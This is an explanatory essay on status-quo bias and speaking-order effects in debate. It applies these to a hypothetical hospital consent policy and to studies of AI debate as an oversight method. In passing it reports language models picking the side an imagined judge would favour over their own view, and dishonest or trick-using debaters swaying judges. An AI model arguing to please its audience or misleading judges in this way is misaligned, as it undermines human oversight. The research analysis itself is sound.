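Neither test fits the original choice between A and B very well, because asking for permission and not asking are different in kind, and dropping the question has no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord note that the simple test also becomes less decisive as the proposed change gets larger, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a good stopping point. They restrict both tests to judgments about consequences, so a judge who thinks the hospital has a duty to ask, whatever the consequences, can set both aside. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than its inventors supposed, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

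### Should existing things count for more?

The tests treat a preference for what exists as an error unless something else supports it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that existence itself could matter. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. On his account, a person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it, and can also value it because of their own relation to it. He adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given.

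Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to argue that status-quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He gives the example of Job, whose children die and who later receives ten more. Job has reason to regret the exchange however good the new children are. Nebel thinks we have similar reasons to preserve great paintings, cultures and institutions. Such reasons can partly defend someone who fails the reversal test. For example, someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence could say that either change would damage valuable existing ways of life. Other reasons may outweigh this one, and it does not justify preserving an existing injustice.

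It doesn't support every harmless habit either. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any cost or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now.

A consent form seems replaceable, more like a traffic rule than a member of Job's family. But it may be part of a relationship of trust that the hospital and its patients have built over decades, which could be worth preserving for its own sake. Cohen's principle would then favour Policy A. But the principle also has to count the patients themselves, who are particular, irreplaceable people, and some of them have tumours that only Policy B would find in time.

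In the threshold model, losing something worth preserving is a further drawback of switching for the hospital, whether or not B turns out better. If the trust is worth 2, the threshold rises from 14/20 to 16/20, or 0.8, the same threshold used by the judge who counted losses double. The two judges would give the same verdicts, but only the judge who counted the trust could say what she was protecting.

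Critics doubt that the principle is needed or sound. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. An old institution would then be worth more than a similar new one, so keeping it would not mean accepting less value. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay, objects that the principle turns a known irrational preference for the status quo into a theory. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu had raised a similar suspicion about Cohen. Nebel agrees with them that the principle is connected to status quo bias, but concludes that the bias is sometimes justified.

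Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, defends the bias on different grounds, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. Bostrom and Ord had already urged caution about arguments of this kind, because a tendency that helped our ancestors survive may not suit modern conditions or make anyone's life go better.

These disagreements matter less when a debate's baseline is arbitrary, because Cohen's principle protects valuable things that exist. If a designer tosses a coin and calls Policy A the present policy of an imaginary hospital, there is no trust to preserve, so a judge who knows about the coin toss can't use Cohen's principle to justify favouring A. She could use it to defend a real hospital's present policy, provided that she says what would be lost.

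### When the judge is undecided

Sometimes a judge can't say whether she is above or below the threshold, because the evidence conflicts or because she can't decide how much consent matters. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1983, summarised by Godden and Walton) thought that presumptions exist for cases like this, when people must act without enough information to reach a judgment. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, similarly describes legal presumptions as practical instructions. A court acts as if the accused is innocent until the evidence meets a set standard, whatever the jurors privately suspect.

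Unlike someone with nothing to decide, the hospital can't leave the question open, because when the next patient comes in for screening, it will either ask for permission or not. Ullmann-Margalit also pointed out that the need to decide isn't a reason to favor either option, so a tie-breaking rule needs its own justification.

In training, a tie is easy to handle. If the judge in the DeepMind experiment had split its eight votes evenly, the author and the critic would each have received half the reward. A hospital can't adopt half of each policy, so the designer of its debate needs another rule for ties. The designer could let the judge answer "undecided" and send the question to the hospital's board, but this favors the present policy, which stays in place until the board decides.

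Another option is to toss a coin. Suppose the judge thinks A and B are equally likely to be better, with G and L both at 10 and c at 4. Switching has an expected value of −4, and a coin toss, which leads to a switch half the time, has an expected value of −2. Keeping A has an expected value of 0, so it is reasonable to let the present policy win ties. If the hospital is new and has no policy yet, neither choice involves a switch, and a coin toss is as good as any other rule.

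## Why could speaking first or last matter?

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof and speaks both first and last in closing arguments. One justification is that the last word makes up for this burden. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?*, argues that the practice violates the defendant's right to due process. German law instead guarantees the defendant the last word, as Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*.

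Speaking last could be an advantage because the last speaker can answer everything the other side has said, and nobody can answer her. This strategic advantage can exist even if the judge weighs every fact correctly. Order could also matter because people may give extra weight to what they hear first (primacy) or last (recency). These effects could help either advocate, and they could occur even if each would read the same speech whether she went first or last.

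### The advantage of the last reply

Kovařík and Carey study the strategic advantage in a simplified game called feature debate. The debaters are asked for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a long list of facts about the world. In the hospital example, this could be the probability that Policy B serves patients better than Policy A. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one fact at a time. They never lie, because the judge could check a false claim and punish it. The judge knows which combinations of facts are common and updates her estimate correctly, except that she ignores why the debaters chose the facts they revealed. She will also hear only a limited number of facts. Each debater is rewarded according to how much closer the judge's final estimate is to their own answer than to their opponent's.

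One debater therefore wants a high estimate and the other a low one. Let φ(x, y) be the estimate after the first of them reveals fact x and the other reveals fact y. If the debater who wants a high estimate speaks first, the opponent will answer each x with whichever y lowers the estimate most, so the best she can get is max_x min_y φ(x, y). If she speaks second, she gets min_y max_x φ(x, y). The first number is never larger than the second:

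max_x min_y φ(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x φ(x, y)

For any x and y, the lowest estimate her opponent can reach after x can't be above φ(x, y), and the highest estimate she can reach after y can't be below it. That includes the best choices on both sides, so speaking second is never worse in this game, however many rounds it has.

It can be a great deal better. Suppose that four facts bear on the hospital's choice and the judge has patience for two, one from each advocate. Her estimate that B is the better policy depends on which two she sees:

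- facts 1 and 2, or facts 3 and 4: 0.9
- facts 1 and 3, or facts 2 and 4: 0.1
- facts 1 and 4, or facts 2 and 3: 0.5

Facts can combine in this way when one changes the meaning of another. Fact 1 might be that a third of patients never return the consent form. That favours B if fact 2 is that most of them forgot, but it favours A if fact 3 is that most of them don't trust the hospital with their records.

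| First fact revealed | If B's advocate speaks second | If A's advocate speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | reveals fact 2, estimate 0.9 | reveals fact 3, estimate 0.1 |
| Fact 2 | reveals fact 1, estimate 0.9 | reveals fact 4, estimate 0.1 |
| Fact 3 | reveals fact 4, estimate 0.9 | reveals fact 1, estimate 0.1 |
| Fact 4 | reveals fact 3, estimate 0.9 | reveals fact 2, estimate 0.1 |

Whatever the first speaker reveals, her opponent can move the judge's estimate to the extreme he wants. Even though every fact is true and the judge's estimates are reasonable, B wins if its advocate speaks second and loses otherwise.

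Kovařík and Carey call the gap between the two extremes δ, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 here. They show that if a coin toss decides who speaks first, the debaters' best answers are all the numbers between the extremes, all equally good. If their answers differ, the second speaker's reward is the distance between them. So if B's advocate answers 0.9 and A's answers 0.1, whoever speaks second gains 0.8 and the other loses 0.8.

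The gap also sets a lower limit on the worst possible error. Any answer between the extremes is equally good for the debaters, so they may give one that is far from the truth. The furthest such answer is at least δ/2 away, or 0.4 in the example, and exactly δ/2 away when the truth is halfway between the extremes. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether reversing the order changes the rewards a lot. If it does, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

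The gap δ depends only on the judge's estimates, so a designer can measure it even in the hospital case, which has no answer key. It shows how much the speaking order alone can move the verdict.

A small gap between the results under the two speaking orders doesn't prove that a debate is reliable. Suppose B is better if and only if six conditions all hold. They do hold, but the judge thinks each is very unlikely, and B's advocate has time to demonstrate only five. If the other advocate fills his turns with irrelevant facts, the judge's estimate of the probability that B is better will stay near 0 whoever speaks last, which is almost as wrong as it could be. This is a version of what Kovařík and Carey call an unfair question.

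### When a reply is worth having

The last speaker has no advantage in feature debate if each fact is a separate piece of evidence whose strength doesn't depend on the others. Each argument then adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the judge's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that B is better divided by the probability that it isn't. If the judge starts undecided, B's advocate has arguments worth 2 and 1, and A's has arguments worth 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. The judge therefore gives B a probability of about 73%, whatever order the arguments come in.

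Kovařík and Carey think this is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, for example when choosing a car. Many judges might also weigh the number of diagnoses and the lack of consent separately. But the value of a rebuttal depends on what came before. In the holiday debate, the two-week passport service mattered only because Alice had said that the judge's passport wouldn't arrive in time. The last turn is therefore likely to be worth more in a debate full of rebuttals than in one that mostly lists considerations.

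In the most extreme case described, the judge must decide whether an odd number of features have an unusual value. She always expects no more unusual values, so each one a debater reveals moves her from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. The last speaker can choose whether to reveal one more.

Another of Kovařík and Carey's examples involves an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely solution. Once a debater mentions the problem, the judge's estimate drops sharply and stays low until the opponent uses a turn to mention the solution. They use this to show how a dishonest debater can waste an honest one's time. The same move could decide the debate if made in the final turn. For example, A's advocate might end by saying that a court struck down a policy like B, and B's advocate would have no turn left to add that an appeal court reinstated it.

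Some instructions to judges make this worse. Judges of school debates often treat a claim as established if the other side doesn't refute it, which encourages students to answer each other. Under that rule, any new claim in the final speech stands because the opponent can't reply. A more careful rule would credit an unanswered claim only if the opponent had time to challenge it. A claim first made in the last turn would get no credit for going unanswered, and the judge would have to rely on her own opinion of it.

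*The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model of trials in which witnesses can't lie and both sides can call the same ones. Neither side ever prefers to present its evidence first, but a side may prefer to go second. The judge may want one side to go first, but only if both sides would rather go second. Like feature debate, the model assumes that nobody lies, so neither result shows what happens when a debater can invent evidence. Kovařík and Carey also say that some real debates might favour the first speaker, because she can frame the question or set a starting point for the judge's estimate.

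### How a judge adjusts a belief

Hogarth and Einhorn proposed the best-known account of these psychological effects in *Order effects in belief updating: The belief-adjustment model* (1992). In their model, people start with a belief and adjust it as they receive evidence:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the strength of the belief after k pieces of evidence, from 0 to 1, and S_(k−1) is its strength just before the latest piece. The term s(x_k) is how strongly that piece seems to support or oppose the belief, from 1 to −1. R is the reference point against which people judge it, which is 0 when they treat evidence as simply for or against. The weight w_k depends on where the belief already stands. If α is the person's sensitivity to evidence, then

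- w_k = α × (1 − S_(k−1)) for supporting evidence
- w_k = α × S_(k−1) for opposing evidence

Opposing evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and supporting evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, people can be more sensitive to one kind of evidence than the other, but a single α for both is enough to show how order effects arise.

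Suppose the hospital's judge starts at 0.5 for Policy B, has a sensitivity of 0.6 and hears one speech from each side. Both speeches are as strong as possible, with values of 1 and −1.

| Order | After the first speech | After the second speech |
|---|---|---|
| B's advocate, then A's | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| A's advocate, then B's | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

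The policy whose advocate speaks last wins in both cases. The speeches are the same in both, so the last advocate gains nothing from hearing the other side first. A judge who treated the two speeches as equally strong, independent evidence and applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would end where she started, at 0.5.

If the supporting speech has strength p and the opposing one has strength q, a little algebra gives the difference between the two orders:

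gap = α² × p × q

In the example, this is 0.6² = 0.36. The gap doesn't depend on the judge's starting belief, so a judge who began at 0.3 would also show a gap of 0.36. If both speeches were half as strong, the gap would be 0.09. The model therefore predicts the largest recency effect when two strong cases oppose each other. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports results that fit this prediction. The recency effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value, and it remained significant even after people were trained to help them understand the task.

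Speaking order should make little difference when one side's case is weak. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2002), people put the probability of guilt at 0.72 when a strong prosecution case came before a weak defence, and at 0.75 when the defence came first.

In this model, order makes no difference if all the evidence points the same way. Each supporting piece leaves a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt, and the product of those fractions is the same in any order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who also receive evidence a piece at a time. A debate nearly always contains conflicting evidence, so the model predicts an order effect.

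The direction depends on the task. The arithmetic above applies to a judge who updates after every piece of evidence. If people give only one answer at the end and the material is short and simple, Hogarth and Einhorn think they use the first item as a starting point and make one adjustment for everything else together, which favours the first item. With complex material, holding everything in mind is too hard, so people adjust as they go even though nobody has asked them to. In a long series, they tire and respond less to each new item. The predictions for mixed evidence are:

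| Evidence | An answer after each item | One answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Movement towards primacy | Movement towards primacy |

"Short" here means up to about a dozen items. A hospital debate with two detailed speeches on each side and one verdict would be short and complex, so under the model the last speaker should have an advantage. A debate with dozens of exchanges might favour the first speaker instead.

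### A week's delay

Psychologists at first thought that the order of arguments always had the same effect. In 1925, Lund gave college students one document that supported a position on a controversial issue and then another that opposed it. The first document had more influence whichever side it took, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Cromwell reported the opposite effect in 1950. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale then studied the question extensively. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, their experiments and others like them sometimes found an advantage for the first message (primacy), sometimes for the last (recency) and sometimes for neither.

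Miller and Campbell (1959) showed that timing could explain some of this disagreement. They split material from a lawsuit for damages into two blocks, one for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. People received the second block either immediately after the first or a week later, and gave their opinions either right after the second block or a week after it.

| Time between the two sides | Opinion given at once | Opinion given a week later |
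|---|---|---|
| None | No clear order effect | Primacy |
| One week | Recency | No clear order effect |

Miller and Campbell based their predictions on how people forget. People forget much of a message soon after hearing it, and the rest more slowly. A person who heard the plaintiff's side a week ago and the defendant's side just now remembers the defendant's side much better. If she hears both today and decides next week, she will have forgotten about the same amount of each, and any advantage of coming first can affect her decision. But in their tests, what people remembered did not account for the changes in opinion, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

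The hospital board could therefore reach different verdicts on the same two speeches depending on when its members read them and vote. If they read A's case and then B's on Monday and vote the following Monday, the result suggests an advantage for A. If they read A's case one Monday and B's the next, and vote immediately, it suggests an advantage for B.

### Mock trials

Trials are more like debates than essays are, because each side knows that the other will speak. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) gave mock jurors either the prosecution's or the defence's evidence first. They also varied whether each side moved from its weakest points to its strongest or the reverse. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, there was a statistically significant recency effect, meaning that evidence heard later had more influence, in three of the four conditions.

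Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure properly. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, changed the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found primacy. Other researchers have found that an early opening statement helps the defence. Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, had already concluded that primacy occurs only under certain conditions.

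Engel and colleagues tested the German and American rules with a case about money stolen from a company safe. The 221 people in their first study read twelve pieces of information, seeing each only once. One group read the five incriminating pieces first and the evidence for the defendant later. Another group read the two kinds mixed together. Halfway through, the experimenters asked roughly half of the participants which verdict they were leaning towards. A second study had 332 participants.

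Both studies found a recency effect, meaning that evidence heard last had more influence. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) cites conviction rates from the version published in 2020 of 32% when the evidence for the defendant came last and 40% when the evidence was balanced. Stating a provisional view made no difference to the order effect, although Engel and colleagues had expected people to hold on to a view they had stated. An eight-point gap is modest for samples of this size, so the agreement between the two studies is more persuasive than the gap. The experiments varied the order of the evidence, not of the closing speeches, which in a real trial come after the jurors have heard all the evidence.

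### Deciding at each step or at the end

Experiments disagree partly because researchers asked for answers at different times. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) describes earlier work in which people formed an impression of someone from a list of traits. When they had to give a judgment after each word, they showed recency, meaning that later words influenced them more. The same happened when they had to recall the words or say them aloud, perhaps because these tasks kept their attention on the later items. In a mock-trial study by Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), people who estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence showed recency. Those who gave a single estimate at the end showed it only if they had received background information.

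Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared the two methods directly. They based their case loosely on that of Sally Clark, whom an English court wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. Their 159 participants read four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Some gave their opinion after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

Among people who judged every piece, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Their verdicts also changed with the order. Among those who judged each set as a whole, the order made no significant difference. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The averages were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance.

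Recency appeared only when people judged the last set of evidence piece by piece. This contradicts the prediction that people facing complex evidence will adjust their judgments step by step without being asked to. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that eight pieces of evidence may not have been demanding enough, or that people who judge a set as a whole may try to fit everything into one coherent story, as Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed. In a story, how the events connect matters more than when a juror learned about them.

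The participants also said how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. When they judged piece by piece, their updates were close to what Bayes' rule required, given those answers. This makes the order effect puzzling, because pieces of evidence with fixed strengths should lead to the same final probability in any order. Small departures from the rule may have added up over eight steps, or people may have thought a piece of evidence was stronger when it came later. If the second explanation is right, telling a judge to update correctly would not remove the order effect, because the order would already have changed how strong she thought the evidence was.

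Not every experiment fits this explanation. Stone (1969) also asked mock jurors for tentative verdicts along the way, but found clear primacy.

### When the first speaker gains

Spottswood (2015) argues in *Ordering Proof* that the side that goes first usually has a slight advantage in real trials. Jurors remember early evidence better, and once they have a theory of what happened, they tend to interpret later evidence as confirming it. He expects later evidence to have more influence mainly when the evidence is extensive and difficult and jurors must decide immediately, but American jurors usually have to wait for the judge's instructions. He accepts that the side that goes second might offset the advantage by hearing the other side's case before choosing its response, but he calls that possibility speculative.

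The effect of speaking order also depends on whether the first speaker addresses the opposing evidence. Insko (1962) varied whether each side in a criminal case discussed the evidence against it. When jurors didn't know beforehand that the facts were in dispute, order mattered only if the first statement ignored the opposing evidence and the second addressed it. In that case, the second had the advantage. When jurors did know about the dispute, a first statement that addressed the opposing evidence had more influence than a one-sided second statement. Debate judges always know there is another side, so A's advocate may do well to mention the 100 missed diagnoses before B's advocate does, and explain why consent matters more.

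The effect of speaking order may also depend on the judge. Kassin, Reddy and colleagues (1990) showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence with one side's explanation either before or after it. People who enjoy thinking hard were influenced more by an explanation that came first, and people who don't were influenced more by one that came afterwards. On a panel split evenly between the two groups, these effects could partly cancel out, so the overall verdicts might look the same in both orders even though many members voted differently.

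The first speaker therefore has the best chance when the judge hears both sides in one sitting, forms a theory early and decides some time later. The first speaker has the worst chance when the judge is already forgetting the first speech, or scores each argument as it arrives and decides immediately. No experiment has tested all these conditions together, so it is hard to say which would matter most when they conflict. In a long debate with a score after every turn, for example, the length is a reason to expect primacy, but the scoring is a reason to expect recency.

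### Separating strategy from psychology

The last speaker may win more often because their replies are better or because the judge gives more weight to the latest speech. Carro and colleagues swapped the order in which simultaneous speeches appeared on the page, which isolates the effect of order on the judge. If the last speaker's advantage appears only when the advocates can read each other's speeches, it probably comes from the replies.

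The distinction affects what a designer should do. Making the speeches simultaneous doesn't correct a judge's own bias towards the first or last speech. Correcting that bias wouldn't be enough either, because a judge without it could still give different verdicts in the four-fact example, where she would see different facts.

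## What happens to AI debate verdicts when the speaking order changes?

Several teams have studied speaking order in debates between language models, and their results conflict. An AI judge deciding moral questions favoured the second speaker, while people judging detective stories favoured the first. Both experiments have a design flaw that could explain much of the effect.

### Moral questions and an AI judge

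The experiment closest to the hospital debate is in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They collected 300 questions of opinion, most of them short moral scenarios, and asked four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take a side on each. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. In one, a web developer could make a lot of money from users' data by switching off a platform's privacy settings. In another, a teacher sees a struggling student cheating in an exam and has to decide whether to ignore it.

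This screening probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas, since a model is likely to waver on those. Some of the remaining questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, are hardly dilemmas.

Each pair of models debated every scenario twice, with a different model opening each time. In these sequential debates, each model had three turns of about 200 words, and then a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked a side. Each of the six pairs had 290 debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if the order made no difference. In five of the pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so there were fewer close debates that the order could affect.

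With 290 debates, the second speaker needs about 163 wins, or 56%, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The second speaker's win rate in those five pairs was therefore at least that high. If the second speaker wins 56% of otherwise even debates, moving a policy's advocate from first to second raises the policy's chance of winning from 44% to 56%, a format effect of 12 percentage points.

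### The first speaker chose the side

In each of these debates, the first speaker also chose which side to defend, and the second speaker had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge, which the team had written to clash with that model's own view. For example, when a model put duty above revenge in one scenario, the team described a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. The models often chose the side this imaginary judge would like over the one they agreed with.

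The real judge was instructed to be analytical and objective and had no such character, so first speakers were often defending a side they had picked to suit a different kind of judge. If the real judge tended to agree with the models' original views, second speakers often got the side it already preferred.

Suppose the judge in the cheating scenario always decides that the teacher should report the student, regardless of what the debaters say or in what order. The second speaker's record then depends entirely on which position each model chooses when it speaks first.

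| What the models choose when they open | What the second speaker defends | Second speaker's wins in two debates |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "ignore it" | "Report it" both times | 2 |
| Both choose "report it" | "Ignore it" both times | 0 |
| One chooses each | "Report it" once, "ignore it" once | 1 |

A judge doesn't need to be this stubborn for the problem to arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that first speakers choose the side the judge likes less in 70% of debates, and that the judge picks its preferred side 80% of the time regardless of order. The second speaker's share of wins is then

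0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

That is 180 wins in 290 debates, well above the 163 needed for significance, and the last word has contributed nothing.

Other results from the same study suggest that something like this happened. Models won more often when they defended the side they had originally favoured, both in debates and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but it would also happen if the judge already agreed with that side. The team then asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare the arguments each debater had written for its own view with those it had written against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the side with the better arguments kept losing, the judge's own opinion is a likely reason.

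Speaking last could still be an advantage. The team also asked the models to choose a side without describing the judge, and the models rarely departed from their original views, but the team didn't run debates with those choices. Such debates would be a good test because the first speaker would usually have the side that the judge seems to prefer. If first speakers kept their own view 95% of the time and the judge behaved as in the calculation above, second speakers would win only 23% of debates unless speaking last helped them.

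The existing debates allow an easier test. When two models chose opposite sides, each defended the same side in both of their debates, speaking first in one and second in the other. If second speakers won most of those debates, the choice of sides could not be the reason. The data are public, so other researchers could check. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that second speakers did well under these rules, but only weak evidence that having the last word was why they did.

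### How often the judge repeated its verdict

Carro and colleagues also measured how often the judge picked the same side when different models debated the same scenario. On average, the more common verdict made up 85.9% of the 12 verdicts per scenario in sequential debates, 84.5% of the 24 in simultaneous debates and 77.7% of the eight in consultancy. They conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably had a substantial influence on the verdicts.

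A judge that decided by coin toss would still look fairly consistent on this measure, because one side usually wins more often by luck. Its average score would be about 64% for eight verdicts, 61% for 12 and 58% for 24. The actual judge was therefore much more consistent than chance in debates, but its 77.7% in consultancy was closer to chance than it looks. A consultant, who spoke without an opponent, seems to have swayed the judge more easily than debaters did.

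These figures also limit how much the order of arguments on the page can have mattered in the simultaneous debates, where the judge saw every debate in both orders. Let a be the usual winner's share of verdicts when its arguments appear in the better position, and b its share when they appear in the worse one. Averaged over all the scenarios,

(a + b) / 2 = 0.845

Since a can't be more than 1, b must be at least 0.69. Changing the page order therefore altered a side's chance of winning by at most 31 percentage points on average. The true figure is probably much smaller, because it would be that high only if page order caused every inconsistent verdict. Differences between the debaters must have caused some of them, as o3 won far more often than the others.

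Speaking order can have a larger effect on questions where the judge is less certain. If Policy A wins 60% of the hospital debates overall, it could win 100% in one order and 20% in the other. A judge that gave steady verdicts about bribery and exam cheating might still respond strongly to order in the hospital debates.

The format also affected how well particular debaters did. The team gave each model an Elo rating, a score used in chess to predict who will win. GPT-4o's rating was −35 in simultaneous debates and −60 in sequential ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went from −88 to −54. These ratings imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini 58% of the time in simultaneous debates but only 49% of the time in sequential ones. If GPT-4o argued for Policy A and Gemini for Policy B, Policy A could be a modest favourite in a simultaneous debate but have only about an even chance in a sequential one. The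 comparison is only suggestive, because the models chose their own sides in the sequential debates and took both sides in the simultaneous ones.

### When the debaters also decide

Speaking order can have a different effect when the debaters themselves reach the verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) describes more than 30,000 discussions of everyday quarrels between GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in pairs or as a group of three. The quarrels came from the 1,000 posts that commenters disagreed on most in a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model gave one of five verdicts, such as that the poster was to blame or that nobody was. The discussion stopped when all the models agreed or after four rounds.

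In the parallel format, each model gave its verdict without seeing the others' responses from that round. GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict. When it was paired with Claude, it did so on 3.1% of the dilemmas, compared with 28.2% for Claude. When it was paired with Gemini, it did so on six of the 1,000 dilemmas (0.6%), compared with 41.2% for Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised their verdicts at similar rates when paired with each other, at 34.1% and 33.3%.

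The contrast is even sharper on the 339 dilemmas where Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed. Claude changed its verdict on about 83% of those and GPT-4.1 on about 9%.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently in the sequential format. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed within the first round on nearly 90% of the dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they did so on only 40%. In the parallel format, where neither could see the other's first verdict, the figure was 66%. So GPT-4.1 moved towards Claude's verdict after reading it, while Claude seems to have moved away from GPT-4.1's. Gemini also followed whichever model spoke before it, and nearly 90% of the discussions in which it spoke second ended in one round.

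To describe these habits, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict a score:

score = leanings + α × (1 if the model gave this verdict in the last round) + γ × (number of models that have already given it in this round)

The first term covers the debater's general preferences and the details of the dilemma. Another term, left out here, counts verdicts from earlier rounds. Its estimated effect was small compared with α.

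Sachdeva and van Nuenen measure how strongly a debater repeats itself (α, which they call inertia) and how strongly it follows those who have just spoken (γ, which they call conformity).

Suppose that a debater would otherwise be evenly torn between two verdicts. The estimates imply these chances of choosing a particular one:

| Model | If it gave that verdict in the last round | If one other model has just given it |
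|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 33% |

GPT-4.1 scores high on both, which explains why its behaviour changes. In the parallel format, it gives a verdict before seeing any other, then keeps repeating it. In the sequential format, it reads Claude's verdict before giving its own and tends to adopt it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the team tested separately, was just as likely to stick to its own verdict but tended to avoid the one it had just read. A designer therefore can't assume that later speakers will follow the first.

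The order also changed the final verdicts when all three models took part. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude third, the group decided that the author was not at fault in over 70% of the dilemmas, a verdict GPT-4.1 leans towards anyway. When Claude moved up to second, the group no longer favoured that verdict, although the models and dilemmas were the same.

The team ran each experiment only once, so a repeat could give a different verdict on any single dilemma, and the models are old and answered without a separate reasoning stage. A larger problem here is that these debaters could change sides, whereas debaters in an AI debate have a fixed side and a reason to defend it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen came closer to this when they told the models in the parallel format to prioritize convincing their opponent. Claude and GPT-4.1 then failed to agree on 18.4% of the dilemmas, up from 9.4%.

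The results are more relevant to a panel of AI judges. If the hospital used three models as judges and had them announce their verdicts in turn, the first verdict might influence the other two and so count for more than one vote.

### Detective stories and human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns, each giving an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story, and earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

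The study mainly tested rhetorical tricks. In most debates, one side used jargon, needless length, fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening facts, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The team also compared speaking positions. When the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% of readers were right, compared with 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%. Over the whole study, the first speaker won about 61% of the verdicts.

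An advantage of 11 points over an even split would mean that speaking order affected verdicts at least as much as the tricks did. But the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so any difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories would look like an effect of speaking order.

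The stories did differ a great deal. Among the readers who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for a story about a missing quarterback, 66% for a stolen necklace, 51% for a missing trophy and 29% for a missing briefcase. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in the quarterback story, the easiest of the four. Suppose that these percentages reflected only the difficulty of each story and that order had no effect. The apparent advantage of speaking first would then depend on which other story shared that order:

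| Stories in which the correct side speaks first | Accuracy when it speaks first | Accuracy when it speaks second | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback and necklace | 69% | 40% | +29 points |
| Quarterback and trophy | 61.5% | 47.5% | +14 points |
| Quarterback and briefcase | 50.5% | 58.5% | −8 points |

The reported gap of about 22 points falls within this range. Liu and colleagues say that balancing the order across stories let them estimate its effect without confounding. Four stories are too few for that, whereas with a hundred, easy and hard ones would be spread fairly evenly between the two groups. The reported margin of error, from about 12 to 32 points, is calculated as if readers were independent, even though everyone who read the same story faced the same difficulty. The larger gap in the debates without tricks comes from just four texts, one for each story.

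The same objection applies to another of their findings. When the debater who used a trick spoke first, readers sided with that debater 67% of the time, compared with 50% when that debater spoke second. The team tried the tricks on both sides of every story, but each side always spoke in the same position, so the first speakers may have had the stronger cases.

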